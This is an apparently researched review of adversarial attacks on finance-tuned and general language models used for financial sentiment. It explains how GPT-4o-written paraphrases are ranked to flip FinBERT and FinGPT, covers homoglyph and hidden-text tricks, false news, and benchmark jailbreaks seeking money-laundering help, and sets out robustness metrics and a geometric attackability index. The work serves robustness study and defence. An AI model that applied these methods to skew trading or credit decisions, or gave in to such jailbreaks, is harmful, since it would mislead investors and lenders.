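# Adversarial robustness of finance-tuned and general language models on financial text

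## The models, the kinds of attack and the measures of robustness

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model's outputs stay stable or correct when someone has written or altered its input to make it fail. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, treat it as one part of a wider property that also covers typing errors, unfamiliar subject matter and differently phrased instructions. Banks, funds and lenders use language models to turn headlines, company reports, social-media posts and borrowers' loan descriptions into numbers. They base trades or credit decisions on those numbers, often with nobody reading the original, so anyone who would gain from a wrong decision has a reason to tamper with the text.

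Using AI for news sentiment or news-driven trading seems to be fairly common. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, asked 27 people in financial technology how often their industry does this, and about seven in ten chose "somewhat common" or stronger. The sample was small and the researchers approached the respondents themselves, so the result only shows that the scenario is not far-fetched.

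Developers train finance-tuned models partly or wholly on financial text, while general models are not specialized for any field. A reasoning model is a general model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers have attacked all of these and disagree about which kind is more robust. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they attacked, how they attacked it, and what they counted as a failure.

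### From headline to decision

The oldest automatic tools for financial sentiment count words from a list, so "loss" lowers the score and "growth" raises it. Language models replaced the list with patterns learned from text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, and similar sentences should get similar lists. To classify sentiment, a developer adds a small final layer and trains the model on sentences that people have labelled. The layer then gives three probabilities, for positive, neutral and negative. FinBERT works like this. A common way to get a single score from −1 to +1 is to subtract the negative probability from the positive one, so probabilities of 0.80 positive, 0.15 neutral and 0.05 negative give +0.75.

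Several models are called "FinBERT". Nie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Financial Applications*, describe a 2019 version, which is BERT trained further on financial text, and a 2020 version trained from scratch on financial communications. Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, distinguish FinBERT-Prosus, trained to classify sentiment on 3,101 labelled news sentences, from FinBERT-Tone, trained on 10,000 labelled sentences from analyst reports.

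FinGPT belongs to the other main family, generative models, which produce text one piece at a time. Its developers trained Llama 2, an open general model from Meta, to answer instructions such as "what is the sentiment of this news?" with "positive", "neutral" or "negative". FinLLaMA (also spelled FinLlama) is also based on Llama 2, but *FinDPO* (2025) groups it with FinBERT as a classifier, which outputs a class instead of writing an answer. XuanYuan is a family of Chinese financial chat models. Its developers trained version 2.0 on a mix of general and financial data so that it would keep its general abilities.

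A general model such as GPT-4o can do the task from a prompt, without financial training. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) gives an example prompt for a score from 1 (highly negative) to 5 (highly positive). Subtracting 3 from the score and halving the result converts it to the −1 to +1 scale. A reasoning model such as o3 or GPT-5 gets the same prompt but generates its reasoning before the score. General encoders such as BERT and its later variant RoBERTa are harder to classify, because they have no sentiment output until someone trains one, and that training may use financial sentences. Experimenters usually still classify them as general.

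What happens to the score next matters a good deal for the damage. Rizvani and colleagues built a trading system whose steps are explicit. A language model first decides which company a headline is about. A sentiment model then scores the headline, the system averages the day's scores for that company, and it averages the daily figures again over seven days. Finally it combines this smoothed sentiment s with the price change Δ that a separate forecasting network expects:

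Σ = w_p × Δ + w_n × s, where w_p + w_n = 1

The system buys if Σ rises above a set threshold, sells short (a bet on a falling price) if Σ falls below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise does nothing. The averaging dilutes an attack. Suppose a company has nine headlines in a day and an attacker changes the score of one from +0.9 to −0.9. The daily average moves by 0.2 and the seven-day average by less than 0.03. If the attacker does the same to all nine, the seven-day average moves by about 0.26. Whether either shift changes the system's decision depends on how close Σ already was to the threshold.

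Some financial systems act directly on a language model's output. The trading agent in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) puts market data and news into one prompt for GPT-4o-mini, a general model, which replies with buy, sell or hold, a number of shares and two exit prices. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Meets Wall Street* that a model's output can also trigger the next automatic step in lending and payments, such as approving credit or blocking a transaction.

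### How the models compare on unaltered text

Most of the evidence comes from one dataset, Financial PhraseBank, which holds about 5,000 English sentences from financial news. Sixteen people with financial knowledge labelled the sentences as positive, negative or neutral for an investor. Five to eight of them labelled each sentence, and they all agreed on a little under half. About 59% of the sentences are neutral, 28% positive and 12% negative, so a program that always answers "neutral" is about 59% accurate. Many researchers therefore report macro F1 instead of accuracy, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms in each class and weights the three classes equally.

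The attack experiments also use other datasets. Twitter Financial News Sentiment contains short posts with three labels, and SEntFiN contains news headlines. StockEmotions has 10,000 texts from social media and forums, labelled bullish or bearish. AnalystTone has 10,000 sentences from analyst reports, and FiQA has 1,111 posts and news statements with scores from −1 to +1.

The lead that finance-tuned models show on PhraseBank may partly reflect training on the same data. Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, tested models on the 2,264 sentences whose labels were unanimous. FinBERT reached 97.2% accuracy and a finance-tuned RoBERTa reached 99.9%, against 93.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, a general model from Anthropic. But several of the finance-tuned models had been trained on PhraseBank. FinBERT-Tone had not, and its 91.7% was statistically tied with the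 92.1% of Qwen 2.5, a small open general model. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) reports larger leads on the whole dataset, with a macro F1 of 0.92 for FinGPT and 0.88 for FinBERT, against just under 0.79 for two mid-sized general models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. *Assessing the Capabilities and Limitations of FinGPT Model in Financial NLP Applications* (2025) compares FinGPT's accuracy of 87.6% with GPT-4's F1 of 86%, but these are different metrics and not directly comparable.

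The most useful comparison is probably Vamvourellis and Mehta's, which splits the sentences by how far the human labellers agreed. On unanimous sentences, FinBERT-Tone and GPT-4o tied, with macro F1 near 0.90. Where only 50–65% of labellers agreed, GPT-4o scored 0.56 and FinBERT-Tone 0.44. Reasoning did not help. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.80 on the unanimous sentences, and GPT-4o did worse when prompted to think first. So the finance-tuned model has little or no advantage over a good general model on unambiguous text, once its familiarity with the test is discounted, and it does worse on ambiguous text.

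Agreement with labellers does not guarantee profit. Bisharat and Hean also scored 221 earnings announcements, and no model's scores were significantly associated with the next day's share return. But in a trading simulation by Rizvani and colleagues, the three finance-tuned models returned 17.0–19.5% over 14 months, compared with 15.2–16.8% for the general ones. That was a single simulation with ten stocks, and the weakest finance-tuned model beat the best general one by 0.2 percentage points.

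The contamination of PhraseBank also affects measures of robustness. When an attacker rewords a sentence from FinBERT's training data, the model is tested on a sentence it was not trained on. Some of the fall in accuracy would therefore have happened with any rewording, even one not designed as an attack.

### Four ways to mislead a model

An attacker could reword the invented sentence "Operating profit fell to €5m from €7m" as "Operating profit came to €5m, compared with €7m a year earlier". The facts are the same and a human reader still sees bad news, but the word "fell" is gone. If the model now labels the sentence "neutral", the attack has worked. Attacks that keep the meaning range from swapping single words to rewriting the whole sentence. Other attacks add a passage instead, which makes it less obvious that the meaning is unchanged.

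An attacker needs to control the wording of the text and usually needs a way to find out which wording works. A white-box attacker has the model's internals and can calculate which changes push it towards a wrong answer. A black-box attacker can at most submit text and look at the output. Liu, Li and colleagues start with white-box calculations in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*. Sources sometimes disagree about which label applies. The working paper *Battle of Transformers* presents its paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, as a white-box attack. In *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, tommijohnsen calls the same method pure black-box because it uses no gradients (the slopes that show how each small change affects the output). Both labels are defensible, because the method uses no gradients but does need the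 target's embeddings, which an attacker can get for a public model like FinBERT but not for a private one behind a fund's firewall.

Other attacks leave the visible sentence unchanged. A Cyrillic "А" looks like a Latin "A" but is a different character to a computer, so a company name containing one may no longer match the company. Web code can hide a clause from human readers while a program still reads it, and some characters have no width, so readers cannot see them. The attacker in Rizvani and colleagues' experiments needs no access to the model. The attacker only has to know that the system trades on headlines, know one stock it trades, and be able to alter the headlines about that stock for a single day, for instance as a dishonest editor or by intercepting the feed.

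An attacker needs even less to use false news. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who can post in public but doesn't know the agent's prompt or model. They contrast this with planting instructions, which requires access to the prompt or a tool's output, and with poisoning, which requires access to the training data or the agent's document store. False news also differs from the other attacks in that the model interprets the text correctly. For example, a sentiment model is right to label a false report of a chief executive's arrest as negative. The failure is acting on the report without checking its source, which tests of sentiment accuracy can't detect.

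In the remaining case, the attacker is the user, who asks a chat model for help with something it should refuse, such as laundering money. The attacker controls the whole prompt and can reword it after a refusal. Researchers call a wording that gets past a model's refusals a jailbreak. *FinSafetyBench* (2026) uses a second language model to write jailbreak prompts against five general models and XuanYuan. The target model does not misread the request here either, and a model that understands finance better can give a criminal a more useful answer.

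### What the measures count

Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the model gets right after the perturbation, which is any change whose effect the experimenter tests. Accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, in percentage points. Both measures need correct labels. Flip rate can be calculated without them, because it is the share of inputs on which the predicted class changes, whether or not the first prediction was right. Definitions of flip rate vary. For hidden text, Rizvani and colleagues count only reversals between positive and negative, so their flip rate leaves out a headline that changes from positive to neutral, even though that change might well stop a purchase.

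Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their aim, but its definition varies between papers. Liu and colleagues define it as successes divided by all items in the dataset. Later in the same paper, they report a fall in accuracy from 89.4% to 36.2% as a success rate of 53.2%, which is the accuracy drop in percentage points. Wang and Saxena count an attack as successful if the agent's action or number of shares differs from its decision without the attack, so an order for 90 shares instead of 100 counts. In *FinSafetyBench*, a judge model scores each answer from 1 for full refusal to 10 for full compliance, so the rate depends on the judge and on the score at which an answer counts as harmful.

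Mean absolute error codes the classes as numbers, for instance −1, 0 and +1, and averages the absolute difference between two sets of answers. *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization* (Can Türetken, 2024) reports values of up to 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. With that coding, 0.67 could mean that 67 predictions in 100 moved one step, or that about 33 moved from one end of the scale to the other. The value also depends on whether the answers are compared with the model's earlier answers or with the human labels, because the error against the labels is above zero even before the attack.

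The change in portfolio return is the return with the attack minus the return without it, using the same prices and costs. If a fund would have made 20% without the attack but makes 18% with it, the change is −2 percentage points, or a tenth of its profit. Some attacks raise the return by accident. Averaging the signed changes offsets losses with these gains, while averaging the absolute changes counts the gains as damage.

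### One hundred sentences, nine results

Suppose a model classifies 100 sentences and gets 90 right. An attacker tries to reword all of them, finds an acceptable rewording for 80 and leaves the other 20 unchanged. After the attack, 30 of the 90 right answers have become wrong. Of the 10 answers that were initially wrong, 2 have become right, 4 have moved to the other wrong class and 4 have not changed. In total, 36 predictions have changed. Suppose 9 of these are reversals between positive and negative, and the other 27 are moves to or from neutral.

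| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | (60 + 2) / 100 | 62% |
| Accuracy drop | 90 − 62 | 28 points |
| Flip rate, any change of class | 36 / 100 | 36% |
| Flip rate, positive–negative reversals only | 9 / 100 | 9% |
| Success rate: right answers made wrong, over all sentences | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Success rate: right answers made wrong, over those right at first | 30 / 90 | 33% |
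| Success rate: any wrong answer after the attack | 38 / 100 | 38% |
| Success rate: changed answers, over acceptable rewordings | 36 / 80 | 45% |
| Mean absolute error, before against after | (27 × 1 + 9 × 2) / 100 | 0.45 |

The same afternoon's work can appear in an abstract as 9% or as 45%, and neither figure is false.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model starts with 60 right answers and loses 24 of them, and none of its wrong answers become right by chance. Its accuracy drops 24 points, which is better than the first model's 28. But the attack's success rate over initially right answers is 24/60, or 40%, which is worse than the first model's 33%. This matters when one model starts near 97% accuracy because it has seen the test sentences and another starts near 80%.

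An attack's measured success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets per sentence. If each rewording has a 15% chance of working and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. A study that allows three tries can therefore report a much higher rate than one that allows a single try, even for the same weakness.

### Does specialist training protect or expose?

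The reason for building finance-tuned models suggests that specialist training should also protect them against adversarial rewording. Araci (2019), in *FinBERT*, argued that general models fall short because financial language is specialised. For example, "liability" sounds bad in ordinary speech but is a neutral heading in a balance sheet. If a model has learned what such terms mean, and that a fall in profit from €7m to €5m is bad news however it is phrased, its output should depend little on whether the word "fell" appears.

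Training on a narrow set of labelled sentences may instead teach a model a shortcut. Kumar and Mishra describe how models rely on single words that happen to go with the right label in the training data, and fail when those words are missing. Financial news is full of formulaic sentences in which profit "rose" or "fell", so a classifier can score very well by tracking the verb. A classifier that relied only on such words would behave like the old word lists. *Sentiment Spin* (2023) reports that GPT-3's rewordings of negative PhraseBank sentences fooled those lists almost 99% of the time.

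Results on unaltered text give the shortcut view some support. *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025) finds that FinBERT generalises poorly beyond the kind of text it first trained on, while larger general models do better after training on the same task. In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment Analysis with Annotators Instruction Assisted Prompting* (2025), FinBERT did worse than plain BERT on the WSBS sentiment dataset. The comparison with BERT is more informative than most because the two models share a design and differ mainly in their training text. However, neither paper tested an attack, and a model that handles unfamiliar text poorly is not necessarily vulnerable to adversarial text.

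On the same paraphrases, FinBERT should change its answer less often than BERT if the first expectation is right, and more often if the second is. Comparing FinBERT with GPT-5 can't show which is right, because those two also differ in size, design and general training. The other kinds of attack are even weaker tests. A Cyrillic letter in a company's name causes errors before any knowledge of finance matters. Whether a model refuses to help a money launderer depends mostly on whether its developers trained it to refuse. With false news, the view that specialism protects a model might even be backwards, since a model that understands how badly a chief executive's arrest affects the share price has more reason to sell.

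## Paraphrases by GPT-4o against FinBERT and FinGPT

Research on rewording attacks in finance began with *Sentiment Spin*, in which Markus Leippold of the University of Zurich used GPT-3, an early general model from OpenAI, to fool word lists. For example, a list of negative words would include "loss" and "declined" from "The company made a loss because sales declined," but probably no words from the paraphrase "The company spent more than it earned because customers bought less."

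Leippold recommended context-aware models such as BERT, which compute each word's embedding from the words around it, and wrote in the working-paper version that these "remain robust". But GPT-3 had written its sentences to defeat word lists. A sentence that describes a loss in plain English without using the word "loss" is a fairly easy case for BERT, so the result is little evidence of how BERT would handle sentences chosen to defeat it.

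Aysun Can Türetken and Leippold then attacked the context-aware models FinBERT and FinGPT directly, using paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The work appeared as Can Türetken's master's thesis in July 2024, as the working paper *Battle of Transformers* that November, and in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* in 2026.

### How the attack chooses a paraphrase

According to tommijohnsen's review of the journal version, GPT-4o first writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence, with instructions to keep its meaning and its facts. Each paraphrase then gets a score:

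score = similarity to the original according to GPT-4o / similarity to the original according to the target

Both similarities are between embeddings of the original and the paraphrase. A high score means that the two embeddings are nearly the same in GPT-4o but quite different in FinBERT or FinGPT.

Some invented similarities, where 1 means identical, show how the ranking works. A paraphrase with a similarity of 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for FinBERT scores 1.02, which is no use to the attacker. One with 0.93 and 0.62 scores 1.50. But a paraphrase with 0.48 and 0.30 would score 1.60 and rank first, although its similarity is low even for GPT-4o and its meaning has probably changed. Because a high ratio doesn't guarantee that the meaning survives, the attack ends with GPT-4o checking that the sentiment is still the same. GPT-4o checks only the three highest-scoring candidates, because checking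 more gained almost nothing.

The score doesn't use the positive, neutral or negative labels, so the attacker doesn't need to know the correct one. Can Türetken's thesis presents this as an advantage, along with not needing gradient calculations or a specially trained attack model. The disadvantage is that the score rewards any movement of the target's embedding, even if the predicted class doesn't change. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) have since built a mathematical theory on this mismatch between two models' embeddings in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*.

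### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the target's embeddings to compute the ratio's denominator. An attacker targeting a fund's private model would have to compute the ratio on a public model and hope that the private one fails on the same sentences. This attack is weaker than the one used for the results below.

The attacker also has to get the paraphrase in front of the model, and two commentators on the paper disagree about how hard that is. According to the investment newsletter klementoninvesting, an attack would be difficult in practice because hedge funds take their text from official news feeds and Twitter, so someone would have to hack the feed. tommijohnsen points to investor relations, the department that writes a company's announcements and aims to shape how people read them. The second argument seems stronger for company announcements, because a company can choose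 between two truthful sentences about its own profit without hacking anything. *Sentiment Spin* had already described companies that adapt their disclosures to the software that reads them. The newsletter's objection does hold for stories written by news agencies.

### How often the predictions changed

The attack changed a large share of predictions on all three datasets. The figures below are those in tommijohnsen's review.

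| Dataset | FinBERT: predictions changed | FinGPT: predictions changed | FinBERT: accuracy | FinGPT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 30% | 22% | 97.2% → 71.0% | 99.2% → 78.5% |
| Twitter Financial News Sentiment | 54% | low forties | – | – |
| SEntFiN headlines | 50% | low forties | – | – |

On PhraseBank, FinBERT went from fewer than 3 errors per 100 sentences to 29, and FinGPT from fewer than 1 to about 21. Both models started with almost every answer right, so nearly every changed prediction was a new error, which is why FinBERT's flip rate of 30% is close to its accuracy drop of 26 points. On the other two datasets, flip rate and accuracy drop are less closely related, since a changed prediction can also correct a wrong answer. klementoninvesting, summarising a 2025 version of the paper, gives similar figures for FinGPT, with about 40% of assessments changed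 and accuracy down by about 20%.

FinBERT's starting accuracy of 97.2% is its usual score on the unanimous PhraseBank sentences, while *Can News Predict the Market?* reports 89.0% for it on the whole dataset. Can Türetken and Leippold therefore probably attacked the unanimous sentences. If so, the 26-point fall occurred on sentences where all the annotators had agreed on the sentiment.

Flip rates may have been higher on tweets and headlines than on PhraseBank because more of the predictions on those datasets were doubtful to begin with, so a smaller change in wording was enough to flip them. Loss of familiarity is a less likely cause, since FinBERT was trained on PhraseBank and had more familiarity to lose there, yet its predictions changed far less often. FinLoRA's *general result* table lists FinGPT's accuracy on the unaltered Twitter dataset as 88.4%, well below the 99.2% it scored on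 PhraseBank before paraphrasing.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari ran something close to a replication and found a weakness of about the same size in FinBERT. They took 185 unanimous PhraseBank sentences, nearly all of those in their sample that FinBERT had classified correctly, and used the same attack to generate up to 40 paraphrases of each. They counted only paraphrases that were close enough to the original according to a small public embedding model. When they tried 4 random paraphrases per sentence, at least one changed FinBERT's answer for about 11% of the sentences. The share rose to 31% with 25 paraphrases and 39% with all of them. Their procedure tries many paraphrases, whereas the original attack ranks them and checks three, and it also uses a different test of similarity.

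### Missing verbs, shrinking losses and the word "fall"

Can Türetken and Leippold identified three kinds of wording on which the attacks succeeded. One compares numbers without stating the direction of change. tommijohnsen's review opens with the sentence "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million", which a model can label positive, then label neutral when it is paraphrased as "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million". This example is puzzling because the paraphrase still contains "increased" and "up". The review then describes the pattern as putting the earlier figure first and replacing "rose to" with "reached", which would turn the same sentence into something like "From EUR 515 million a year earlier, operating profit reached EUR 566 million". A reader has to compare 515 with 566 to see that the news is good. FinBERT and FinGPT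 often fail to make this comparison and label such sentences neutral.

Sentences about shrinking losses cause a different error. "The company narrowed its net loss" is good news even though the verb describes a decrease. If GPT-4o rewords the sentence to say that the net loss "fell" or "dropped", the facts are unchanged, but FinBERT changes its label from positive to negative.

A little algebra shows why this wording is hard for any method that scores words separately. Suppose a program gives one number to the noun and one to the verb and adds them, and a total above zero means good news. Write P for "profit", L for "loss", R for "rose" and F for "fell". To read all four combinations correctly, the program needs

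P + R > 0 and L + F > 0 (profit rose, loss fell)

P + F < 0 and L + R < 0 (profit fell, loss rose)

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives P + L + R + F > 0, while adding the two in the second gives P + L + R + F < 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of numbers works. The program has to treat the noun and the verb together.

BERT's design allows it to do that, so the failure must come from FinBERT's training. Part of the explanation is probably that "narrowed" mostly describes losses and deficits in financial news, so a model can treat the word by itself as positive and still be right nearly every time. "Fell" is also used for profits, sales and share prices, where it is usually bad news.

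In the third group, one word outweighs the rest of the sentence. The review's example is a forecast that sales will be between EUR 950 million and EUR 1 billion, which is neutral because it gives no earlier figure for comparison. When the paraphrase says that sales are expected "to fall between" those amounts, FinBERT labels it negative. This is the least convincing of the three examples, because a hurried human could also read "sales are expected to fall" as a decline before reaching the numbers. An editor would probably change the sentence for that reason, and it is doubtful that such a paraphrase fully preserves the meaning.

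tommijohnsen concludes that both models match surface features of the wording and do not reason about what it means. The examples support this for the sentences that failed, but most sentences didn't fail. GPT-3 defeated the word lists on almost 99% of negative sentences, while GPT-4o, a stronger model with 25 attempts and a ranking built for the purpose, changed FinBERT's answer on 30% of PhraseBank. The two experiments differ in other ways, but if FinBERT merely tracked verbs, GPT-4o should have managed much more than that, since it can remove the verb from almost any sentence. FinBERT seems to have learned a good deal about how financial sentences work, and to fall back on single words when the construction is unusual.

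### Flips to neutral and flips to the opposite class

FinGPT's errors were mostly in one direction, and its most common change on all three datasets was from positive to neutral. These changes affected 35% of its positive predictions on the Twitter dataset and 36% on SEntFiN, while changes from positive to negative stayed below 11%. FinBERT changed predictions from positive to neutral about as often as from neutral to positive, and it also reversed some outright. The review reports over 20% for FinBERT's positive-to-negative changes on PhraseBank, but it is unclear whether this is a share of positive predictions or of all changes. Under either reading, about 6 in 100 sentences changed from positive to negative.

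The highest mean absolute errors in Can Türetken's thesis, 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT, allow a rough check of the pattern in the review. The check assumes that these errors measure the difference between answers before and after the attack, with a reversal counting double, and that they belong to the datasets with the highest flip rates. If 54 in 100 FinBERT predictions changed and the changes add up to 67, then 13 were reversals and 41 were smaller moves. For FinGPT, 42 changes that add up to 48 would mean 6 reversals and 36 smaller moves. About a quarter of FinBERT's changes would then be reversals, compared with a seventh of FinGPT's, which fits the pattern.

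The difference matters to a trader because a neutral score only removes a signal, but a reversed one can put the trade on the wrong side. tommijohnsen therefore argues that FinGPT's advantage is larger than the flip rates suggest. The review attributes FinGPT's shift towards neutral to its broader training on several tasks. The three kinds of failure suggest a somewhat different explanation. A sentence that has lost its direction word looks like a plain statement of figures, which is usually neutral, and one that has gained a misleading "fell" looks negative. FinGPT's errors may come mainly from the first problem and FinBERT's from both. Counting the class changes separately for each kind of paraphrase would test this.

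### GPT-4o as author and judge

The flip rates measure robustness only if the paraphrases kept the original sentiment, and in tommijohnsen's account the only check on that is GPT-4o, which also wrote the paraphrases. If GPT-4o misinterprets a financial phrase, the same error may lead it to write a paraphrase that changes the sentiment and then label the sentiment as unchanged. The experiment would then count FinBERT's new answer as a failure even though it was right.

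GPT-4o is a good but imperfect judge of financial sentiment, matching 81% of PhraseBank's human labels in FinLoRA's table. This figure overstates its unreliability as a check on paraphrases, because it includes sentences on which people disagreed, and because deciding whether two sentences have the same sentiment is easier than labelling one from scratch. But the attack searches for extreme cases, which magnifies the effect of small error rates. Suppose GPT-4o would wrongly approve just 2% of its own paraphrases, independently of one another. The chance that a set of 25 contains at least one such paraphrase is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. The attack may then rank that paraphrase near the top, since a real change of meaning is likely to move the target's embedding. The 2% is an invented figure, so this does not show that the published flip rates are too high, but it does show that the check would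 have to be very reliable before one could accept them.

The replication only partly helps. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari measured similarity with a model other than GPT-4o, so at least that judgement was independent. But embeddings capture topic as well as sentiment, so two sentences that differ only in "rose" and "fell" can have quite similar embeddings. The best check would be to have people label the paraphrases without seeing the originals, as sixteen people once labelled the dataset.

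Both targets are finance-tuned, so the results can't show that specialist training made them fragile. In the review, tommijohnsen nevertheless writes that the strongest general models "read", while models like FinBERT "pattern-match". The attack could not have tested this on GPT-4o. With GPT-4o as the target, the numerator and denominator of the ratio would be equal, so every paraphrase would score exactly 1 and the attack could not rank them. GPT-4o would also have approved each paraphrase as having the same sentiment before classifying it, so it would rarely appear to fail. A fair test would need an attacker and a judge unrelated to any of the targets.

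FinGPT changed its answer less often than FinBERT on every dataset, but it is also far larger and built differently, so the comparison doesn't show how finance tuning affects robustness. A comparison of FinBERT with plain BERT, trained on the same labelled sentences and attacked in the same way, is still missing.

According to the review, Can Türetken and Leippold propose three defences: adding successful attack sentences to the training data, combining models of different designs, and rewriting every sentence into a standard form before classifying it. Retraining on attack sentences is the simplest, but an attacker who can get the retrained model can compute the ratio again and look for new weaknesses. tommijohnsen notes that rewriting is hard because financial language has no agreed standard form.

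Tests on unaltered text give some support for combining models. The system in *FinSentLLM* (2025) feeds the outputs of finance-tuned and general sentiment models into a second classifier. It reached 91.0% accuracy on the whole of PhraseBank, about two points more than FinBERT alone. Its resistance to attack would depend on whether its member models fail on different sentences, which a test on unaltered text can't establish.

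### Rewording, drift and disagreement without an attacker

Journalists reword things all the time without trying to fool anyone. The newsletter klementoninvesting considers this the more practical lesson of the experiment, since a trading system's decision could depend on a reporter's choice of synonym. It adds that language models now write a growing share of financial news, including the summaries at the top of Bloomberg articles. A classifier may therefore often receive a machine's paraphrase of a human's sentence, which is roughly the input used in the attack.

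The published flip rates greatly overestimate this everyday risk, because the attack picks the worst of 25 versions and a reporter writes only one. The replication gives a better estimate. With 4 random paraphrases, at least one changed FinBERT's answer for about 11% of sentences. The rate for a single random paraphrase can't be higher than 11%, and it must be at least a quarter of that, or just under 3%, because four paraphrases can't change the answer more than four times as often as one. An innocent rewording by GPT-4o therefore probably changes the answer between 3% and 11% of the time on clear sentences that FinBERT at first gets right. That is a real source of error, but without an attacker, some of it should cancel out when a system averages many headlines.

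Financial language also changes over time. In *Quantifying Semantic Shift in Financial NLP*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared news about 110 large US companies across four periods between late 2019 and mid-2022. They measured how much word frequencies differed between periods, with 0 meaning no difference. News from the first months of COVID scored 0.20 against news from just before it and 0.24 against news from the interest-rate rises of 2022. They also trained models to predict the next day's share return from the news. The squared error of a small BERT-type model rose from 2.80 before COVID to 40.95 during it, which means its typical miss grew from about 1.7 percentage points to 6.4. The squared error of an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, rose only from 3.08 to 3.74.

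Sun and colleagues attribute the jump to the change in language, but their design makes that hard to accept. They trained a fresh model within each period and tested it on the last fifth of the same period, so no model trained on 2019 news was tested on pandemic news. For the COVID period, the last fifth fell in March 2020, when share prices were moving by several percent a day. A forecast of no change would also have missed by several points, so the LSTM's small error on those days is the result that needs explaining. In the 2022 period, the BERT-type model did better than the LSTM, with an error of 5.09 against 6.47. None of the models was finance-tuned, so the experiment can't show how well FinBERT's training holds up on newer text.

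The comparisons that include both kinds of model use a different sort of noise, sentences on which the human labellers disagreed. *FinSentLLM* reports results for two general OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5, and *Can News Predict the Market?* has the matching figures for FinBERT. The labellers all agreed on 2,264 of the dataset's 4,846 sentences, so one can calculate each model's accuracy on the other 2,582 from the two published accuracies.

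| Model | Unanimous sentences | All sentences | Disputed sentences only (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 97.2% | 89.0% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.2% | 82.9% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 93.5% | 80.7% | 69% |

FinBERT's lead over GPT-4o mini grows from 2 points on the clear sentences to about 10 on the disputed ones, but Vamvourellis and Mehta found that GPT-4o beat FinBERT-Tone on the most disputed sentences. Together, these results do not settle whether finance-tuned models cope better with ambiguity.

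A difference in training data probably explains the contradiction. The FinBERT in the table was trained on PhraseBank, while FinBERT-Tone was trained on analyst reports. When labellers disagreed about a sentence, the official label is the one most of them chose, and a model trained on those labels has an advantage that has little to do with understanding the sentence. *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* excludes FinBERT from its PhraseBank and FiQA tests for this reason.

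## A geometric measure of which sentences can be flipped

Some sentences keep the same predicted class under every paraphrase that GPT-4o produces, while others change class after a light edit. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (June 2026) investigate how the two groups differ, and whether the models' internals can be used to tell which group a sentence belongs to. Their theory compares two models, one that checks whether a paraphrase preserves the meaning and one under attack. A sentence is vulnerable if some paraphrase barely moves its embedding in the first model but moves it a long way toward a wrong class in the second.

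### Two embeddings and a budget

The model under attack is the target, M. The other model is the proxy, P, which stands in for a human judgement of meaning. The attacker may use any paraphrase whose proxy embedding lies within a distance η (eta), called the budget, of the original's. When the proxy's embeddings all have length 1, a distance of η corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − η²/2, so a budget of 0.4 allows paraphrases with a similarity of at least 0.92.

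The theory treats wording as if it could vary continuously, so that calculus applies. A list of numbers, u, describes a small change of wording, and u = 0 is the original sentence. For example, the first number might measure how far the sentence has moved from "rose" towards "reached", and the second how far its clauses have changed places. For small changes, both embeddings move roughly in proportion to u. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in an embedding changes per unit of each number in u. With Jacobians J_M for the target and J_P for the proxy, the target's embedding moves by about J_M u and the proxy's by about J_P u.

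The squared length of each movement comes from multiplying it by itself:

target: uᵀAu, where A = J_MᵀJ_M

proxy: uᵀBu, where B = J_PᵀJ_P

The symbol ᵀ means swapping a table's rows and columns. A and B give two measures of the size of a change in wording, and the attacker looks for a change that is small under B but large under A.

### The worst change within the budget

In these terms, the attacker wants the largest uᵀAu for which uᵀBu is at most η². The best change uses the whole budget, because enlarging any cheaper one would move the target further. At the best change, no small adjustment that keeps the proxy distance fixed can increase the target distance. By the standard method of Lagrange multipliers, this requires

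Au = λBu

for some number λ, which mathematicians call a generalised eigenvalue of the pair (A, B). Multiplying both sides by uᵀ gives uᵀAu = λuᵀBu = λη². Each solution therefore moves the target by a squared distance of λη², and the attacker picks the solution with the largest λ, written λ*:

worst squared displacement = η²λ*

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call λ* the attackability index. Its square root is how far the target can move per unit of budget. If the target and the proxy were the same model, A would equal B and λ* would be 1. For the same reason, GPT-4o's ranking of paraphrases could not attack GPT-4o. A change that moved the target without moving the proxy would make λ* infinite, so in practice the researchers add a small constant to B.

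### Movement towards another answer

A large change in a sentence's embedding does not necessarily change the predicted class. FinBERT's last layer chooses between two classes by computing a score wᵀe + b, where e is the embedding, w is a fixed vector and b is a constant. The sign of the score determines the class. Its absolute value is the margin γ, which equals the embedding's distance from the boundary between the classes if w has length 1. With three classes, the relevant score is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes.

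Only movement along w changes the score. The change is wᵀJ_M u, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it to η√Σ_w, where

Σ_w = wᵀJ_M B⁻¹J_Mᵀw

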